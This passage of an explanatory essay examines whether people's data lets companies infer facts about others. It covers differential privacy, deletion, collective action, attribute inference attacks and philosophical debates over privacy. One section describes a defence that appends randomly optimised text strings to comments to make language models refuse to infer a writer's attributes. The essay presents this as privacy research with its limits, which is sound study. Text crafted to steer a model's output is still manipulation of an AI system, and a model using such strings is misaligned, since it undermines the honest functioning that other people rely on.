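The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 0. It will approve an applicant whose job scores 1 whatever the other details are, because the lowest possible score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For an applicant whose job scores −0.9, the bank needs to know more. If this applicant's location is 1, the score is at most −0.9 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.9, so the bank can reject the application without asking about income.

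With Tran and Fioretto's method, a person reveals one detail at a time, starting with the one likely to reduce uncertainty about the prediction most. The process ends when the missing details can't change the prediction, or are unlikely to. On a set of credit records, many people didn't need to reveal any sensitive details, and most needed to reveal two at most. Across several tasks, people could reveal as little as 10% of their information without making the predictions less accurate.

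The method has advantages for privacy. A bank that never learns an applicant's income can't leak it, and has less data to use if it later tries to infer something else. But the bank reaches the same conclusion about the applicant as it would have with the full record. The method can ask for less because it estimates the missing details from the ones it has, using correlations in other people's data, and uses those estimates to decide what to ask next.

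The 10% figure is a best case, and the models had learned from contributors' full records. The experiments also tested decisions such as loan approvals, so they don't show that 10% of someone's data would reveal their religion. In the donated ChatGPT logs, though, Llama guessed gender almost as well from the first 5% of each chat history as from all of it.

### Why deleting one record changes little

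Suppose 3,000 of the supermarket's 10,000 contributors said they had depression, and one of them later asks it to delete her answer. The share reporting depression falls from 30% to 2,999/9,999, or 29.993%. The supermarket will go on scoring other customers almost exactly as before, and will score her the same way if she still shops there.

Researchers are developing methods to remove a deleted record's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. But even a perfect method would produce the model the company would have had without that record, which would be almost identical to the original.

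If Clara has her data deleted after she and Ben have both sold theirs, the platform loses the 0.22 that only her data provided. It keeps the 0.405 it can infer from Ben's data, which is nearly two-thirds of what it knew about her.

Deletion works better against other privacy problems. It can remove a fact that a company holds about a person, and retraining a model without a record can remove what the model memorized from it. Deletion also helps when the company uses the deleted record to score the target. If Hanna, the piano teacher, has her loyalty-card history deleted, the supermarket has nothing to base her diabetes score on until she shops with the card again. Deleting a contributor's record also has more effect when few others resemble it, as with DNA from a close relative.

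### What a target can hide

Targets have more control over the clues about themselves than over the pattern. Hanna can pay cash for her foot cream. A forum user can remove revealing details from a post, although Wang and Feamster found that people are poor at recognizing them.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, built software that does this for the user. The software uses an open language model to find the words that the model attends to most when inferring a given attribute. Another model infers the attribute, explains each step, and then rewrites the parts of the text that revealed it. The software then repeats the process.

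On a set of synthetic comments, GPT-4o correctly inferred 71% of the writers' attributes from the original text and about 27% after GPT-4o had rewritten it. An earlier rewriting method lowered this slightly further, to 26%, but the new method did better in most other tests. A model scored the rewritten comments about 87 out of 100 for preserving the meaning, remaining readable and not adding false information.

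The researchers also tried adding a string of text to the end of a comment to make the model refuse to answer. They found each string by replacing parts of it at random and keeping the changes that made a refusal more likely. The table shows the results for Llama 2, an older open model with 13 billion parameters.

| Attribute | Correct from original text | Correct after rewriting | Correct with added string only |
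|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| Location | 74% | 7% | 0% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% | 0% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% | 0% |
| Income | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Rewriting worked very well for places, which a few specific words often reveal, but much less well for income. It may have removed most of the useful clues about gender. Yan and colleagues count gender as another weak point, but 53% accuracy is close to chance if the writers were evenly split between men and women.

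With both defences, the open models were right less than 5% of the time overall, down from around 50%. This makes the added string look more effective than it is, because someone who gets a refusal can still guess. When the researchers allowed for random guesses, the figure was about 13–16%. Finding a string also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the researchers didn't have for GPT-4o or Gemini. Anyone who noticed the string could delete it before asking.

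Rewriting has practical limits too. The tests used synthetic comments, and a user who asks GPT-4o to rewrite a draft reveals the original to OpenAI. Many services also need some of the revealing details. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can disguise their home town but still has to describe the rash.

### Acting together

If one refusal achieves little, a large group might achieve more by refusing together. In the two-person example, Clara and Ben could agree not to sell. If Clara trusts Ben to keep his word, she will turn down $45, because selling alone would lose her privacy she values at $100. The platform would have to offer one of them more than $100 to break the agreement. Even if the other then accepted $45, the platform would pay over $145 for information worth $125.

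This works because both of them value their privacy highly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in their model, people who value their privacy less than the platform values the information always sell. A million people will include many such sellers, and the company doesn't need many. A boycott would have to leave the supermarket with only about 80 contributors out of a million to widen its margin of error to ten percentage points. The organizers would also have to reach people who don't know they belong to the group, and a boycott can't remove what models have already learned.

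A boycott is more likely to work against a company that can learn only from its own visitors. Google trains its model for each website on that site's own data, so if too few visitors to a small site accept cookies, Google stops making estimates for that site.

When some people refuse consent, the remaining data can also become more useful. Aridor and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect, the share of users the travel company could recognize over time rose by 8%. They think one reason is that some privacy-conscious people switched to opting out. These people had previously deleted their cookies or used private browsing, which made each of them look like several new visitors. Opting out removed those false visitors from the data.

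A data trust is a more formal way for people to act together. It holds its members' data and decides on their behalf who may use it, so it can refuse offers that members would accept individually. But it controls only its members' data, and a company can learn the same pattern from other people's data.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a more ambitious intermediary. It would collect everyone's data, including that of people who refuse to share with the platform, and remove from the sharers' data whatever it reveals about those who refuse. If Clara sells her data and Ben refuses, the intermediary subtracts 0.9 times Ben's data from Clara's and gives the platform only the result, which on its own reveals nothing about Ben.

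Ben would have to give his data to the intermediary to keep it from the platform, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme works only if people can trust the intermediary completely. In this example, the scheme would also reduce the platform's knowledge of Clara from 0.5 to about 0.02, making her data almost worthless to it, because nearly everything her data reveals about her also reveals something about Ben. This contradicts their claim that the platform would learn as much as before about people who share. They briefly mention a simpler alternative, letting people decide whether a company may use others' data to choose the ads or services they receive, but people would have to trust the company to honor their choice.

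Collective action may work better when it makes a revealing clue common. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) points out that using a private messaging app can reveal someone's politics if most of its users belong to one movement, even if nobody else can read the messages. Suppose 10,000 activists and 10,000 other people in a city use such an app. Anyone seen using it has a 50% chance of being an activist. If 480,000 more non-activists start using it, the chance falls to 2%.

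## Do anonymization and differential privacy protect the person inferred about?

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set a goal for publishing statistics about people. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, restated it in *Differential Privacy* (2006) as the requirement that access to a database reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. Meeting this goal would protect Hanna, the piano teacher, from the diabetes score her supermarket calculates from other customers' records. Anonymization falls well short of the goal, and Dwork proved that no useful database can meet it. She instead proposed differential privacy, which protects the people who contribute data but allows group inference by design.

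### Anonymization hides the record but keeps the pattern

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes Dalenius's goal as a formula:

Pr[P(i) | M(D)] ≈ Pr[P(i)]

P(i) is a fact about person i, such as "Alice smokes". D is the database, and M(D) is whatever its owner publishes from it. The formula means that reading M(D) should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that Alice smokes.

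Suppose a health survey removes names and blurs other identifying details until the 100 participants in Alice's ZIP code look alike. Nobody can tell which record is hers. But if 99 of the 100 smoke, anyone who knows where she lives can conclude that she very probably smokes. They would draw much the same conclusion about a neighbour who never took part.

Hanna is in the neighbour's position. If the supermarket deleted the name of every member of its diabetes club before training its software, the data would still show that members buy sugar-free sweets and foot cream. Hanna's score would stay at 40%, whether or not the data met the legal test of anonymity. Anonymizing Hanna's own purchases would help more, because the supermarket could no longer attach the score to her name. But it could still print a diabetes advertisement on the receipt of an unnamed customer who bought the same items.

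### Why no useful database can meet the goal

Dwork's example is a person's height. Suppose people regarded their exact height as a secret, and a database gave the average height of women of each nationality. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That reveals little on its own, but if the database gives the average as 66 inches, they know that she is 64 inches tall, even if her own height is not in the database.

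The full proof, by Dwork and the computer scientist Moni Naor, extends this to any useful database, under some technical conditions. A database is useful only if it gives readers answers they couldn't have predicted. An informant who has seen the data can use those answers as the key to a code.

Suppose four yes-or-no answers in the database are 1011, and the informant wants to pass on a secret about Hanna, written as 0110. The informant compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

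| | |
|---|---|
| Secret | 0110 |
| Answers from the database | 1011 |
| Informant's note | 1101 |

All 16 possible secrets are equally likely to someone who has only the note, but someone who also has the published answers can repeat the comparison and recover 0110. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this, because a version of the code still works when they are only roughly right. The goal can be achieved only if the database publishes nothing or only noise.

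The proof relies on a contrived situation, since an informant who knew Hanna's secret could just tell it. It shows that no publisher can guard against all outside knowledge, not that every publication exposes someone. But group inference also combines outside knowledge with a database, and it needs no informant. Someone who knows that Hanna buys sugar-free sweets and foot cream can learn from the database what such purchases usually indicate.

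Encryption can meet a goal much like Dalenius's because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With a database, the researcher and the snoop read the same statistics, and may even be the same person.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Because a publication can expose someone whose data isn't in it, Dwork chose a goal that depends only on the effect of a person's own record. A procedure K that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

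Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can affect the results, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's participation makes no result more than about 10.5% more likely. If an insurer that consults the results has a 20% chance of rejecting Terry Gross without her record in the data, including it can raise that chance to at most 22.1%.

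The limit loosens quickly as ε grows. When ε is 1, one person's record can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. Lu and Sridharan (2026) note in *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* that some organizations use values as high as 20, at which the factor is about 485 million. The formula guarantees little privacy at that value, though the system may leak far less than the formula allows.

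The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise. In the earlier example, 3,000 of the supermarket's 10,000 contributors said they had depression. One person can change that count by at most 1. With an ε of 0.1, the supermarket adds noise with an average size of 1/0.1, or 10 people. It is smaller than 30 people 95% of the time. A reader who sees a count of 3,008 can't tell whether any particular contributor said yes.

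The noise hardly affects what the supermarket learns about everyone else. It shifts the estimated share of people with depression by less than 0.3 percentage points in most cases. Combined with sampling uncertainty, it widens the margin of error from 0.90 to about 0.94 points. *RAPID* (2026), which proposes a way to measure attribute inference, points out that differential privacy doesn't directly limit how accurate such inferences are, because they rely on patterns across the population. The paper recommends testing for that risk separately.

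Small groups get more protection. If only ten contributors share Hanna's age, district and diet, adding noise of about 10 people to the count of those with diabetes makes it almost useless. Differential privacy can hide a pattern based on very few people, including one that an analyst might have used against someone outside the dataset.

Dwork uses the term "group privacy" for the protection that differential privacy gives several contributors together. The data of c people can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(εc). With an ε of 0.1, a family of four can make a result at most 49% more likely, but 100 people can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. She writes that the limit should weaken as the group grows, because the purpose is to publish facts about large groups. This use of the term is unrelated to the view that groups have privacy interests of their own.

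### What a smoking study reveals about people outside it

The usual illustration is a study showing that smoking causes cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the population smokes and 3.6% of people get lung cancer. An insurer that knows nothing more assumes a risk of 3.6% for everyone. Researchers then follow 10,000 smokers and find that 14% get the disease, compared with 1% of non-smokers. The insurer now estimates every smoker's risk at 14%, nearly four times as high as before.

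That includes smokers who took no part in the study. If a smoker did take part, withdrawing would have changed the 14% by less than 0.01 percentage points. With differentially private noise, the insurer might see 13.8% or 14.2%, but the smoker's premium rises in all of these cases.

Dwork acknowledges that under differential privacy "a bad disclosure can still occur". The guarantee is that the person's own data won't cause it, and that nothing the person could have done would have prevented it. This is reassuring for someone deciding whether to join a study, but it also means that refusing to join won't prevent the inference.

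NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly says in the announcement of its guidelines that differential privacy measures the risk to people "when their information appears in a dataset".

### Science or a violation of privacy?

The designers consider it a strength that differential privacy allows such inferences. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Dwork, Naor and eight other researchers argue that the smoking study did not violate the privacy of a later smoker. To say otherwise, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the technical version of the argument. If a publication violated privacy whenever it let readers learn more about someone, then publishing that smoking causes cancer would be a violation.

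The ten researchers were defending the US Census Bureau, which planned to use differential privacy for its 2020 results. Kenny and colleagues had tested a method that estimates a person's race or ethnicity by combining how common their surname is in each ethnic group with the ethnic mix of the neighbourhood where they live. For about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, the estimates were as accurate with the differentially private data as with the 2010 census data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. The ten researchers replied that it had worked as intended, because it kept the statistical pattern and protected the people who had filled in the census.

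The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff draws the opposite conclusion in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination and social sorting*. He argues that a company can profile people without re-identifying any contributor, because it can apply a trained model to anyone, and that differential privacy lets it do this while advertising the best available privacy protection. He makes the same criticism of federated learning, which trains a shared model on users' own devices without collecting their raw data. Mühlhoff calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists". Predictive privacy is his term for a person's claim not to have sensitive facts about them predicted, without their knowledge or against their will, from other people's data.

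Mühlhoff and the designers of differential privacy agree on what the mathematics allows. A differentially private model can estimate a stranger's ethnicity or illness, and the estimate would be almost the same if any one contributor's data had been left out. They disagree about whether to call this a violation of privacy, which no experiment could settle. The designers use the term only for what a person's own record reveals, while Mühlhoff also uses it for what other people's records reveal about that person. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) adopts the designers' narrower meaning but treats Mühlhoff's concern as a separate question about whether facts about people who share Alice's characteristics are too sensitive to publish, regardless of whose records produced them. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026), also a technical paper, is closer to Mühlhoff's usage and says that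 using knowledge about populations against individuals can be a serious privacy threat.

Some of the disagreement is factual. Mühlhoff says the promise of strong anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive data, and that the industry seems to promote differential privacy to keep discriminatory businesses viable. He gives no survey or experiment to support either claim, and the Census Bureau had its own obvious reason to use differential privacy, which was to keep its respondents' answers confidential. Even if more people share, extra contributors add little once a company has a few thousand typical ones, as the supermarket's margin of error shows. Extra contributors would matter more for a rare or stigmatized illness, which few people would disclose without a promise of anonymity.

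If a person moved house, the estimate of her ethnicity would change but her ethnicity would not. The designers conclude from the change that the estimate "is not about the individual", but it shows only that the estimate is uncertain. A landlord who used the estimate to reject her would be acting on a belief about her.

### When a model reveals a pattern that wasn't known

The smoking example seems harmless partly because everyone already knows that smoking causes cancer. But a company's model may contain patterns that few people know. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tested how much such a model adds to what someone could already infer.

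In an attribute inference attack, someone who knows part of a person's record uses a trained model to infer a missing sensitive detail. Imputation is the ordinary statistical method for filling in a missing detail without the model. It takes the known details v and chooses the value t that is most common among similar people:

guess = the t with the highest Pr(t | v)

Researchers had reported several successful attacks, but had not checked whether imputation would do just as well. Jayaraman and Evans compared two of these attacks with imputation at inferring gender and race in census data, and gender and ethnicity in Texas hospital records. Imputation was more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. For ethnicity in the hospital records, for example, imputation was right 72% of the time, while the attacks were right 58% and 60% of the time. Always guessing the most common ethnicity was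 also right 72% of the time. The exception was gender in the census data, where one attack was right 63% of the time and imputation 59%, so Jayaraman and Evans slightly overstate the result when they say that earlier attacks revealed nothing more than imputation does.

The attacks in that comparison used only the model's answers. Jayaraman and Evans then designed one that also uses the activity of the model's neurons, its internal units. The attacker starts with records where the sensitive attribute is known and finds the neurons that are more active for people who have it. The attacker then uses the activity of those neurons to rank the people whose attribute is unknown. The table shows how many of the 100 patients ranked most likely to be Hispanic actually were, depending on how many records from the same population the attacker already had.

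| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Attack using the model's answers | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Attack using the model's neurons | 64 | 51 | 50 |

With 5,000 records, the three methods are tied within the margin of error. With 50, imputation does no better than choosing patients at random, which would be right about 28% of the time, the share of patients who were Hispanic. The attack on the neurons is still right about half the time, because it uses a pattern the model has already learned and the attacker could not learn from so few records.

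Earlier researchers had argued that differential privacy prevents attribute inference, because they defined the risk as the difference in an attacker's accuracy between people whose records trained the model and people whose records didn't. Differential privacy does limit that difference. Jayaraman and Evans instead compare an attacker's accuracy with and without the model. Suppose an attacker guesses correctly 24% of the time without the model and 50% with it, whether or not the person's record was in the training data. The risk is then zero by the first measure and 26 percentage points by the second.

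Jayaraman's *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models* also reports the results of the same attack on the neurons of a model trained with differential privacy. About 49 of the top 100 guesses were right with or without the added noise, and the figure was nearly the same for people outside the training data. Imputation got 62 or 63 right in this test, so the attacker had no reason to use the model. The test shows that the noise doesn't weaken the attack, but it doesn't measure the more worrying case of an attacker who knows little about the population.

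Access to a model's neurons is also often restricted. Anyone can download an open model and inspect its neurons, but most companies let outsiders see only their models' answers. With 50 records, using a model's answers alone still raised the number of correct guesses from 24 to 33.

### Attribute privacy for advertising

Since differential privacy allows group inference, researchers have looked for guarantees that protect against more of it. Zhang and colleagues proposed attribute privacy, which hides how common a chosen sensitive attribute is in a group. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) applies attribute privacy to the reports advertisers receive about their campaigns.

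Advertisers use these reports for market research. A company that sells meal kits might show busy people two versions of an ad, one with a toddler and one without. If the toddler version gets more orders, the company learns that many people in the audience are probably parents. It can then test other ads on busy parents to learn more. The same method works with far more sensitive audiences, such as one that an advertising company labels "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests".

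Several proposals for more private advertising add differentially private noise to these reports. The noise hides whether a particular person clicked, but not what the audience has in common. Hogan and colleagues compare the smoking study with a report showing that members of a particular science-fiction book club have an unusually high rate of cancer. That report reveals something about the health of a few identifiable people rather than a cause of cancer, and an advertiser who uploaded the club's mailing list would know who they are. This makes the inference much harder to defend as just science.

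Attribute privacy would hide the club's cancer rate, but it needs far more noise than differential privacy. Suppose an ad goes to 1,000 people, and that people with cancer click on it 5% of the time and others 1%. The expected number of clicks is 50 if everyone has cancer and 10 if nobody does. Differential privacy has to hide a difference of one click, and attribute privacy a difference of 40, so the noise must be roughly 40 times as large. At an ε of 1, the noise would typically be about 40 clicks, which would make the report nearly useless. If people with and without cancer were equally likely to click on an ad, its report would need little extra noise, so the advertiser could still compare, for example, two slogans for soap.

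Someone also has to decide which attributes count as sensitive and estimate how strongly each one affects clicks. Hogan and colleagues prove that no advertising system can fully meet the guarantee and be even minimally useful, because advertisers expect to learn something about their audiences. They suggest concentrating on the attributes people most want to keep private. Even then, the guarantee limits only what a report reveals about its audience, so an advertiser that has learned the pattern elsewhere can still apply it to Hanna.

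### Demographic coherence

In *Enforcing Demographic Coherence*, Bun, Carmosino and colleagues (2025) also start from the harm predictions can do, but their guarantee is weaker than differential privacy. They prove that every differentially private release meets it if ε is small enough, and that some releases meet it without being differentially private. Stricter versions of the guarantee require a smaller ε.

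To test a release, its publisher splits a dataset at random into two halves and prepares the release from the first half only. An analyst then uses the release to build a model that scores everyone in both halves from −1 (confident that the person lacks an attribute) to 1 (confident that the person has it). The random split should make the two halves similar, so if their scores differ too much, either overall or within a subgroup such as women or middle-school teachers, the release has revealed something about the people in the first half.

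The paper illustrates this with two similar people, Asahi and Blair, who both avoid publicly rating films with queer themes. A streaming service publishes Asahi's film ratings without a name, but doesn't publish Blair's. If a model then scores Asahi 0.8 for being queer and Blair 0.1, the publication has harmed Asahi, whether or not the guess is right. The test uses only the scores, so it works even when nobody knows whether either person is queer.

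But if the model scores both of them 0.8, the release passes, even though Blair, whose ratings the service never published, is just as exposed as Asahi. Bun and colleagues considered comparing predictions before and after a release, which would have detected this exposure. They rejected the idea because there is no point in publishing a release that doesn't change anyone's predictions, which is much the same reason Dwork gave up Dalenius's goal.

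A weaker guarantee should allow more accurate statistics, but so far this has mostly not been shown. Bun and colleagues analyse only differential privacy itself in detail, and they expect that using it to meet their guarantee would usually require an ε too small to be practical. The test also needs large subgroups, because in small ones two people landing in different halves can produce a big difference by chance.

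### Predictability

Lu and Sridharan consider an attacker who has stolen part of a dataset and wants to know about the people in the rest of it. Their measure, predictability, is how much a publication improves the attacker's guesses:

gain = error using the stolen records − error using the stolen records and the publication

Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 people, of whom 400 smoke. A thief steals 500 of the records from a server that happens to hold the records of only 50 smokers, and so assumes that 10% of the other 500 people smoke. The owner then publishes that 40% of the whole dataset smokes. The thief can now work out that 350 of the other 500 people smoke, so each of them has a 70% chance of smoking. The expected squared error of the thief's guesses falls by 0.36, from 0.57 to 0.21.

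Differential privacy would barely help. With an ε of 0.1, the noise would usually leave the thief with an estimate between 64% and 76%. Lu and Sridharan prove that a procedure can have a very small ε and still give an attacker a large gain. A procedure can also have a large ε and give an attacker only a small gain, so they recommend limiting both ε and the attacker's gain.

If the stolen records had been typical, with 200 smokers among 500 people, the thief would already have guessed 40% and would learn nothing new from the publication, so the owner could release it without extra noise. The measure can allow useful statistics in this way, but the owner has to list the sensitive questions in advance and estimate which records a thief is likely to get. It also protects only the average person in the unstolen part of the dataset. A smoker outside the dataset gets no protection from what the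 1,000 records reveal about smokers in general.

### An expert vote on who counts

Most specialists who measure privacy deliberately exclude people whose data was not in the dataset. For *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 experts how to measure the privacy of synthetic data, which consists of artificial records produced by a model trained on real ones. The panel recommended counting attribute disclosure, meaning the inference of a sensitive fact about someone, only for people in the original dataset.

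The panel voted in three rounds during 2024. Pilgram and colleagues' preprint reports that 11 of the 13 members agreed with this statement in the last round, ten of them strongly. One was neutral and one disagreed. The reasoning resembles the designers' argument about smoking. A hospital required to prevent accurate predictions about outsiders would have to remove the relationships between symptoms and illnesses that make its data useful for preventive medicine.

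The same recommendation says that counting accurate predictions about people outside a dataset "requires a broader ethical framework", and the paper also says that publishing data can harm them. The organizers chose the panel's members for their technical knowledge of privacy measures and included no patients or members of ethics committees. The vote is good evidence of what specialists think these measures should cover, but it doesn't settle what people outside a dataset are owed.

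The choice greatly affects the numbers a data owner reports. The panel recommends comparing how well an attacker can predict a sensitive attribute for people in the dataset and for similar people outside it. Suppose synthetic hospital records let an attacker distinguish people with diabetes from people without it with an AUC of 0.90 for the hospital's patients and 0.88 for everyone else. The difference is 0.02, so the hospital could report almost no attribute disclosure, even though an attacker could predict whether Hanna has diabetes almost as well as for one of the hospital's own patients.

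## Does an inference from other people's data violate a person's privacy?

Hanna, the piano teacher, might feel that her supermarket has pried into her health by giving her a 40% chance of having diabetes, based on other customers' purchases. The designers of differential privacy would say that it has not, for the reasons they gave in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, but philosophers who write about privacy are divided. The argument on Hanna's side has three premises:

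1. Learning a sensitive fact about someone against their will violates their privacy.
2. A well-supported inference is a way of learning a fact.
3. It makes no difference whether the evidence came from that person or from other people.

If all three are true, a company can violate the privacy of someone who has disclosed nothing sensitive. Each of them has serious critics.

### Is it wrong just to know?

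Suppose Hanna feels faint during a lesson, and a pupil's mother, a nurse, realizes that Hanna is diabetic. The mother has learned a sensitive fact against Hanna's will, but few people would say she has violated Hanna's privacy. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote in 1975 that you can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at or listening to him, but not "by simply knowing something about him". *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) builds on her view.

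Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, whom Mainz is answering, think the right extends further. In their example, an actress, Annabel, posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that a geneticist could tell from it that she has a rare disorder. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her privacy because she never intended to reveal the disorder. To separate the inference from the publication, they also imagine Sherlock Holmes deducing the disorder from Annabel's stories at a party and telling nobody. They accept that Holmes infringes her right too, if he makes an effort to work out something he knows she wants to hide.

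Mainz thinks this is too demanding. In his example, Tim, a data scientist, knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. His neighbour Jones owns one and loves talking about it, but keeps his vote private. If Tim can't help inferring how Jones votes, he would seem to have a duty to look away from the truck, or to cover his ears when Jones talks about it.

This is a good objection to policing people's thoughts, but a supermarket draws conclusions only because somebody decides to build and run the software. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues against Thomson that privacy can sometimes require people to suspend judgment about others' private affairs. He admits that his argument depends on disputed claims, such as that people have enough control over their beliefs, but a company that can switch off a model does have that control.

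A person's privacy can also be violated without anyone learning anything about them. On one account, reading a diary diminishes the writer's privacy because the reader learns facts from it. Munch argues in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy* that an intelligence agency might violate people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy in this sense. Likewise, a score inferred about a person could violate that right even if no employee ever reads it.

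The first premise therefore needs narrowing. It is more defensible to say that seeking out a sensitive fact about someone without good reason is wrong when the person evidently wants to keep it private. This version covers software built to find diabetics but not the nurse.

### The prediction gap

The supermarket's score is only a probability, so it isn't obvious that the shop has learned anything about Hanna. Mühlhoff's concept of predictive privacy avoids this problem, because a prediction can violate it without being right. Mühlhoff, in *Predictive privacy*, requires only that someone makes the prediction without the person's knowledge or against their will, and that it could result in unequal treatment. (His abstract has "and" instead of "or", which would leave out a customer who knows about the prediction and objects to it.)

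Mühlhoff's main criticism of such predictions concerns what he calls the prediction gap. Statistics describe populations, so someone who uses a study of smokers to predict something about Alice, who smokes, is betting on a single case. He argues that traditional statistics does not justify this step, and that more accurate predictions would not make it legitimate to treat people differently.

The inference has two steps. The first goes from "40% of customers who shop like this have diabetes" to "Hanna has a 40% chance of having diabetes". Doctors reason this way when they tell a patient the odds of surviving an operation, and they seem to have no better option if they know nothing more about the patient. The second step is to treat Hanna as a diabetic, which discards the uncertainty. Mühlhoff has a stronger case against this second step, but a company may never take it. The advertiser in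 the earlier example made money by writing to anyone with more than a 2.5% chance of being ill, without concluding that any of them was.

The prediction gap is also hard to reconcile with the second premise, because if a prediction is an unjustified bet, the supermarket hasn't learned that Hanna has diabetes. Mühlhoff can keep his conclusion because his definition doesn't mention knowledge, but he then has to explain why the wrong is a loss of privacy and not simply discrimination. He answers that prediction opens up a new domain of information about people, which nobody recorded and which others can misuse.

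### How sure does an observer have to be?

Munch defends the premise more directly. He sets out the reasoning behind most group inferences as a statistical syllogism:

Most Fs are Gs.
*a* is an F.
So *a* is probably a G.

The inference justifies a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, but perhaps not an outright belief. Critics can therefore say that a probable guess doesn't give anyone access to a fact. Munch replies that privacy matters partly because people may abuse what they find out, and someone who wants to harass gay men may be satisfied with a strong probability that a man is gay. He argues that if the reasons for protecting privacy apply to probable guesses, the protection should too, and he calls this "credal privacy".

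The legal scholars Cofone and Robertson also treat privacy as a continuum. They use Bayesian statistics to model loss of privacy by how much other people know about someone. Suppose the supermarket discovers four more of Hanna's habits, each twice as common among people with diabetes as among people without it, and each independent of the others. The probability that she has diabetes rises from 40% to 57%, then 73%, 84% and 91%. It would be arbitrary to say that she kept all her privacy until one of those steps and then lost it. The inference could still be wrong, but so could a medical record, and nobody thinks that reading a medical record is harmless for that reason.

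Wrong guesses are harder to classify. Munch raises the case of a gay man who seems, from the available evidence, almost certainly straight. Observers become more confident about his private life but move further from the truth, and it isn't clear whether he has lost privacy. This matters for group inference because, if the supermarket's score is calibrated, 60% of the customers who share it don't have diabetes. Mühlhoff would count them as victims along with Hanna. Someone who defines privacy as other people's lack of knowledge would have to say that the score reveals nothing true about their health, except that they belong to a group in which diabetes is common.

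### What courts do with bare statistics

Courts face a similar problem. In a standard example, a bus damages a car, nobody sees its colour, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in the city. A Massachusetts court refused to let a jury hear a similar case, and in studies large majorities of mock jurors have been unwilling to hold a company liable on evidence like this, even though 80% should satisfy a civil court, which needs only to find a claim more likely than not. If 80% isn't enough to establish whose bus it was, 40% hardly seems enough to establish anything about Hanna.

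Philosophers often explain the courts' reluctance by comparing statistics with testimony. If the bus had been red, a decent witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the buses. Hanna's score is more like weak testimony than a market share. She buys sugar-free sweets and foot cream partly because she has diabetes, and without it she would probably shop differently and get a lower score. A score based only on her age and postcode would be the same whether or not she had diabetes. Some group inferences are therefore bare statistics in the courts' sense, but many are not.

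*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* offers a moral explanation. A trial can seriously harm the defendant, so the state must take care not to harm anyone wrongfully, and bare statistics leave open the possibility of innocence in a way that the state can't ignore. This is an objection to imposing liability based on the statistic, but not to a judge knowing that Blue Bus runs 80% of the buses. The comparison with courts therefore supports limiting what a company does with a score more strongly than it supports banning the company from calculating one.

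The courts' caution about statistics would also be an odd defence for the supermarket. That caution protects the person the statistics might be used against, but arguing that weak evidence puts nobody's privacy at stake would use it to protect the company that gathers the evidence.

### Does the source of the evidence matter?

Munch compares statistical inference with X-raying someone's safe. If a company can infer the safe's contents as reliably as an X-ray could reveal them, he sees no principled reason to object only to the X-ray.

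Mainz sees a difference in how the company got the information. He defends what he calls the Inference Principle, which says that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The person with the X-ray machine had no right to look, but Tim heard about the truck from Jones himself and learned from public data how truck owners vote. Mainz argues that if each step was legitimate, it is hard to see where a violation could have occurred.

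Mainz applies the principle to a case in which Facebook uses what people have openly said about their own political views to infer the politics of a friend who has never joined the site. He denies that this in itself violates the friend's privacy, since everyone makes such guesses about friends of friends. He thinks the scale and accuracy of Facebook's guesses make no difference in principle, but that Facebook may still do wrong by using them to manipulate voters.

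The principle is modelled on Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that any distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. A common worry about such theories is that harmless steps can add up to something harmful. For example, a passer-by may glance at Hanna in the street, but she could reasonably resent a stranger who compiled a year of such glances into a record of her movements. Mainz replies to a related worry, about inequality, that it doesn't seem unjust for one person to know far more than another about a third. This is plausible for neighbours but less plausible for a company with predictions about millions of people who know very little about it, an imbalance Mühlhoff calls "prediction power".

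Mainz also concedes that the principle would not apply to information obtained illegitimately through deception, and this exception may matter more in practice than the principle. Mainz says it might cover a doctor who asks a patient two innocent-sounding questions, knowing that the answers together will reveal something the patient wants to hide and that the patient doesn't realize this. A supermarket seems to act much like this doctor if it offers loyalty-card discounts knowing that it will search the purchases for signs of illness and that customers have no idea.

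### The twins and the diabetes club

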